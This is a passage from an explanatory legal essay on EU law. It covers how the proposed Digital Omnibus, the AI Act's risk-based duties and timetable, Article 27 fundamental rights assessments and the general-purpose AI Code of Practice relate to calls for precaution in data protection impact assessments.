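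Their comparison shows that environmental law gives the public more rights, but not that these rights lead to better decisions. The two scholars concede that some EIAs are mere "window dressing", and they leave the effectiveness of environmental law outside their study. A developer can choose poor alternatives to make its own plan look better, and an authority can collect comments and disregard them. Controllers could treat a public DPIA the same way. The case for copying the EIA would be much stronger with evidence that public comments had often changed projects or prevented damage.

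### Which demands lawmakers have met

Lawmakers have made the most progress on the demand for a common European list of processing that needs a data protection impact assessment. Słok-Wódkowska and Mazur argued that differences between the national lists led to different standards of protection. Mazur also surveyed these lists across the EU and the European Economic Area, according to a seminar summary from DELab UW.

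Under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, would draft a common list and the Commission would adopt it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that this would end separate national lists. In a draft of 21 May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) instead let the EDPB establish the list itself. The EDPB would have to publish it within nine months after the new rules start to apply and review it at least every three years. National lists would remain valid until the common list was published. An explanatory note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), described the change as one of the draft's simplifications, with one list replacing 27.

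Like the rest of the Digital Omnibus, the common list is not yet law. If Parliament and the governments adopt it, it will only partly follow the environmental model. The EIA directive combines a compulsory EU list with a second list of projects for which member states can decide whether to require an assessment. The draft would replace the national DPIA lists, so a supervisory authority worried about a new kind of software would have to persuade the rest of the EDPB to add it.

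The EDPB would also have to publish a list of processing that does not need a DPIA. National authorities may already publish such lists, but they don't have to. An exemption makes sense for familiar, harmless processing, but if the EDPB exempted a kind of software before anyone understood its effects, Article 35 would not require controllers to look for them. In February 2026, EDRi (2026) accepted that common rules could be legitimate but warned that wider exemptions might weaken preventive safeguards and leave more of the assessment to controllers.

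The May draft does little for the other demands. It does not change the provision on consulting data subjects, require controllers to publish their DPIAs, or explicitly require them to study alternatives. It does require the EDPB to produce a common template and method for DPIAs, which the EDPB could use to ask controllers about alternatives and about what they do not know. The draft would also link the two places where Mazur thought precaution might apply, the DPIA and Article 25. Controllers and companies that process data on their behalf would have to pay particular regard to the EU lists when designing safeguards, although the draft does not mention the precautionary principle there.

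NGOs have gained more rights outside the Digital Omnibus. In 2022, the Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20) that national law may let consumer associations sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from a data subject. Since June 2023, member states have also had to apply a directive that lets approved organisations sue businesses when breaches of certain EU laws, including the GDPR, harm consumers collectively. This partly meets the demand for access to justice, but the directive protects consumers against businesses, so it would rarely help with software that a public authority uses to allocate care or benefits. The AI Act has also introduced a fundamental rights impact assessment for some AI systems.

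Mazur has also looked for collective rights in the law on public documents. She wrote a 2018 article on access to information as a collective alternative to an individual right to explanation. In a 2021 article listed by DELab UW, she asks whether public access to documents can make automated decision-making more transparent. Laws on public documents generally let people request information without showing that a decision has affected them. These laws could help residents examine a public model such as RiskER, but would not normally give them access to a private bank's credit software.

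## Precaution in EU artificial intelligence law after 2019

Four and a half years after Mazur's article appeared, the EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. There is no known evidence that her article influenced it. The Act gives most duties to the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and fewer to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The GDPR, by contrast, makes the controller responsible for safeguards in software that another company may have written.

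The Act is narrower than Mazur's subject in that it covers only AI systems, which leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. It is unclear whether the Act covers a statistical model as simple as RiskER.

### How the AI Act assigns duties by risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The relevant harms are mainly those to health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. The heaviest duties apply to the uses that lawmakers considered most dangerous.

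Article 5 bans some practices. Employers, for instance, may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of a general image generator breaks these bans only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

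The Act's next category after the bans is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet a list of requirements. Under Article 6, this category includes AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses fall into eight areas, including education, employment, policing and the courts. They include assessing creditworthiness and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits or health care. The Act therefore covers many of the decisions that Mazur's public health route leaves out.

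A provider can exempt a system from the Annex III list if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

Under Article 7 the Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already there. It must consider how many people a system could affect, whether they could easily reverse the result, and whether the system has caused harm or raised significant concerns. The Commission can therefore act before anyone has proved harm, and it can take effects on groups into account. If a danger appears outside the eight areas, however, Parliament and the governments have to amend the Act.

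Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The estimates must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. A company selling a hospital predictor, for example, would have to consider that doctors might neglect patients with low scores, because people are known to rely too much on software.

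It would not have to list effects that nobody could reasonably foresee, which most concerned Mazur. The Act deals with these mainly through monitoring. Providers must collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale. Słok-Wódkowska and Mazur had found no equivalent duty in data protection law. The 2026 amendments made this duty more flexible. The Commission no longer has to impose a standard monitoring plan, but must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

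The amendments also help with a problem that Mazur raised about RiskER. She wanted someone to check whether criteria such as ethnicity made its predictions less accurate, which is difficult without data on ethnicity. Providers and deployers may now process such sensitive data, under strict conditions, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but the new provision does not require anyone else to do so.

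### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council set the new dates in July 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
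| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules outside the high-risk regime |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank could therefore keep using an old credit model indefinitely without meeting the new requirements, although the GDPR would still apply.

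Exempting the systems that have been in use longest is hard to defend on precautionary grounds, because the harms that are most difficult to predict appear after years of use. The practical argument for the exemption is that companies cannot easily rebuild every old system at once, and without standards they would have to guess what the law requires.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

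Article 27 is the Act's closest equivalent to the DPIA. It requires public bodies and private companies providing public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, if the system is on the Annex III list. The duty also applies to anyone using AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to systems for critical infrastructure, or to an ordinary company that uses AI to select job applicants, even though the law treats that use as high-risk.

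Under Article 27, the deployer describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they face. It also sets out how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. Article 27 differs from the DPIA on consultation and publication, the two aspects of the DPIA that Mazur criticised.

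Article 27 does not include the GDPR's weak duty to seek the views of the people affected. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests only that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

There has been more progress on publication. The deployer must send the results of its fundamental rights assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in an EU database and include summaries of that assessment and of any data protection impact assessment. The public will be able to read most of these entries, but not those on policing, migration and border control. Banks and insurers do not have to publish a summary.

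The deployer still decides whether to go ahead. It notifies the authority of the results of its assessment but does not need approval, and the authority would normally step in only later. Article 27 does not require the deployer to list what it does not know. It also does not require the deployer to study alternatives or the consequences of not using the system, the step that Mazur found missing from the DPIA.

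Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer may copy relevant parts of its DPIA into the new assessment or refer to them. This avoids duplicate work but also carries over any gaps in the DPIA. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises much of the Act, must produce a questionnaire to help deployers. The questionnaire could include optional questions about alternatives and unknowns, which would bring the assessment closer to Mazur's proposal without a change in the law.

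### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The clearest use of the precautionary principle is in a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Act has separate rules for these models, which require providers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

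Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. In recital (g) of its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories recognise the important role of the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". They therefore recognise that they should extrapolate current trends in the adoption and development of models when they identify systemic risks.

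A company that follows this recital considers what its future models may be able to do as well as what its present model can do. If each new model has given better help with dangerous biological experiments, for example, the company should take into account that the next one may be better still. The chapter's detailed commitments put this into practice. For each systemic risk that it divides into tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

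This is the closest match between Mazur's proposals and the later rules, because the principle guides an organisation's own risk assessment, as she wanted it to guide the DPIA. But the uncertainty here is about the future abilities of a few very powerful models, while she was writing about automated decisions about people. A recital also only helps to interpret the commitments and does not add one.

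The EU courts' demand for evidence in *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* applies to public authorities, so it does not stop a company from voluntarily preparing for a more speculative risk. To restrict a model because of a trend, the Commission would need data to support both the forecast and the expected harm.

The European Commission publishes the official copy of the code, which also has chapters on transparency and copyright. Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, has to sign the form, according to the European Commission's invitation to providers. Under the safety chapter, a signatory commits to:

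- write a safety and security framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it;
- identify and analyse systemic risks before putting a model on the market, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not;
- monitor the model afterwards and review the framework at least once a year.

The company itself judges which risks are acceptable. Its framework must explain whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to proceed, but the company may answer that they have none. As with the DPIA, nobody has to publicly compare acting with not acting.

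In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises that, for signatories, it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Companies that have not signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Signing does not prove compliance, and the 2026 amendments confirm that the code creates no legal presumption of it.

The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Without one, the Office would find it hard to check the forecasts companies make under recital (g).

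### Whether the Act is precautionary

Some legal scholars read the AI Act as a compromise between precaution and proportionality. In their view, lawmakers were precautionary in banning the most dangerous uses of AI, and kept the rules proportionate by imposing few or no duties on most other AI.

The bans are weak evidence for this reading, because few of them depend on scientific uncertainty. In social scoring, an organisation rates people's behaviour and then treats them unfairly because of the rating. Lawmakers banned it mainly because it conflicts with dignity and equality. A new study of its effects would be unlikely to change their minds, whereas the Commission's 2000 guidelines require precautionary measures to remain open to review as evidence arrives. The new bans on intimate images respond to abuse that was already widespread. The 2026 regulation does not mention the precautionary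 principle, and uses "precautionary" only about seeking a court's permission for an inspection.

Other parts of the Act are more plausibly precautionary. The Commission can list a new use because of well-documented concerns, and providers must keep looking for harm after they sell a system. Both rules allow for incomplete evidence. Parliament and the Council also count "unpredictable model behaviour" among the specific risks that the high-risk requirements address.

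Ljupcho Grozdanovski and Jérôme De Cooman argue that the risks in the Act are essentially violations of rights, which are hard to quantify. Scientists cannot measure a loss of dignity the way they could count BSE cases. If a recruitment program rejects more women than men, researchers can measure the difference, but a court has to decide whether it is unlawful discrimination, and more data would not settle that question.

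This limits how far the precautionary principle can apply to AI but does not exclude it. Judging whether a program discriminates requires knowing how it treats people, which may remain uncertain for years. Precaution can help an authority decide what to do in the meantime.

### Measuring risks to rights

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that quantification and fundamental rights are compatible. A court or regulator can rank one interference as more serious than another without assigning a monetary value to privacy, as courts already do when they balance rights. But they find that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance contains a specific method for calculating risk, and the choice of method can change the result.

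Probability is already ambiguous. Suppose a hospital predictor has a 0.1% chance of overlooking any one resident. In a region of four million people, it would overlook about 4,000. A provider could present the same system as safe or dangerous depending on which figure it used.

Missing data cause a further problem. A company that follows 300 patients and observes no harm could report a probability of zero, although a standard 95% confidence calculation would allow for a true rate of up to about 1%. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a cautious assessor can use the upper end of such a range, while someone trying to avoid unnecessary regulation may prefer the lower end. This choice looks purely technical, but it determines how scientific uncertainty affects the calculation.

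The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, and s(E) is its severity. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm rated 1,000 has an expected risk of 0.1, while one with a 1 in 2 chance of a harm rated 1 has an expected risk of 0.5. The formula ranks the second system as worse, even if the first could kill someone and the second could only cause a short delay.

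Gasiola and colleagues therefore propose that an assessor first identify the systems that could cause sufficiently severe harm and only then estimate how likely that harm is. The assessor would also weigh the system's purpose and the costs and benefits of regulating it. They argue that the Act already implies this order. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions, and the ban does not depend on an estimate of how often the technology would cause harm. Similarly, lawmakers list a use as high-risk before a provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk.

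This approach suits precaution because it does not automatically dismiss a severe danger whose probability cannot be reliably estimated. It could still miss slight harms that add up, such as the small annual loss of public money that is part of Mazur's concern about whole communities. To catch these, an assessor would have to measure severity across the population before deciding which systems to examine further.

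The scholars also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation of probability puts their system in a lower category. A company that treats unobserved harm as impossible has a reason to collect less data. They recommend making estimates under several interpretations, which would make a convenient choice easier to notice.

The 2026 amendments made such choices harder for the public to detect. A provider that exempts its system from the high-risk list must still document its assessment, register the system and give the assessment to the authorities on request. But the public register will no longer include a summary of the provider's reasons, so journalists and NGOs will see that a company has claimed an exemption but not why.

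### Benefits, costs and innovation

Martin Ebers, whose study of the Act received industry funding, objects that the Act ignores the benefits of AI and regulates too much. The funding is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it does not make him wrong. A hospital that abandons a useful predictive tool because compliance is too expensive may also harm patients.

The Act takes some account of benefits. The Commission must consider the likely benefits of a use before adding it to the high-risk list, and the medical and safety exception to the ban on emotion recognition reflects a similar judgement. Ebers has a stronger case about individual systems, because a deployer conducting an assessment under Article 27 must describe possible harms but not what people would lose without the system.

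His objection supports Mazur's on this point. She wanted the DPIA to include a comparison of action and inaction, which would force organisations to consider the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. An organisation taking this kind of precaution might keep a useful but imperfect system while it looks for a safer one.

The Act leaves some room for the research that Mazur offered in reply to the innovation objection. She thought this research could also improve existing technology. The Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Each member state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, where companies can test new AI under official supervision.

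A sandbox can reduce uncertainty while a product is still being developed, but a short trial may not reveal effects that take years to appear. Ebers mainly objects to the cost of the high-risk requirements, which research and sandboxes do not remove.
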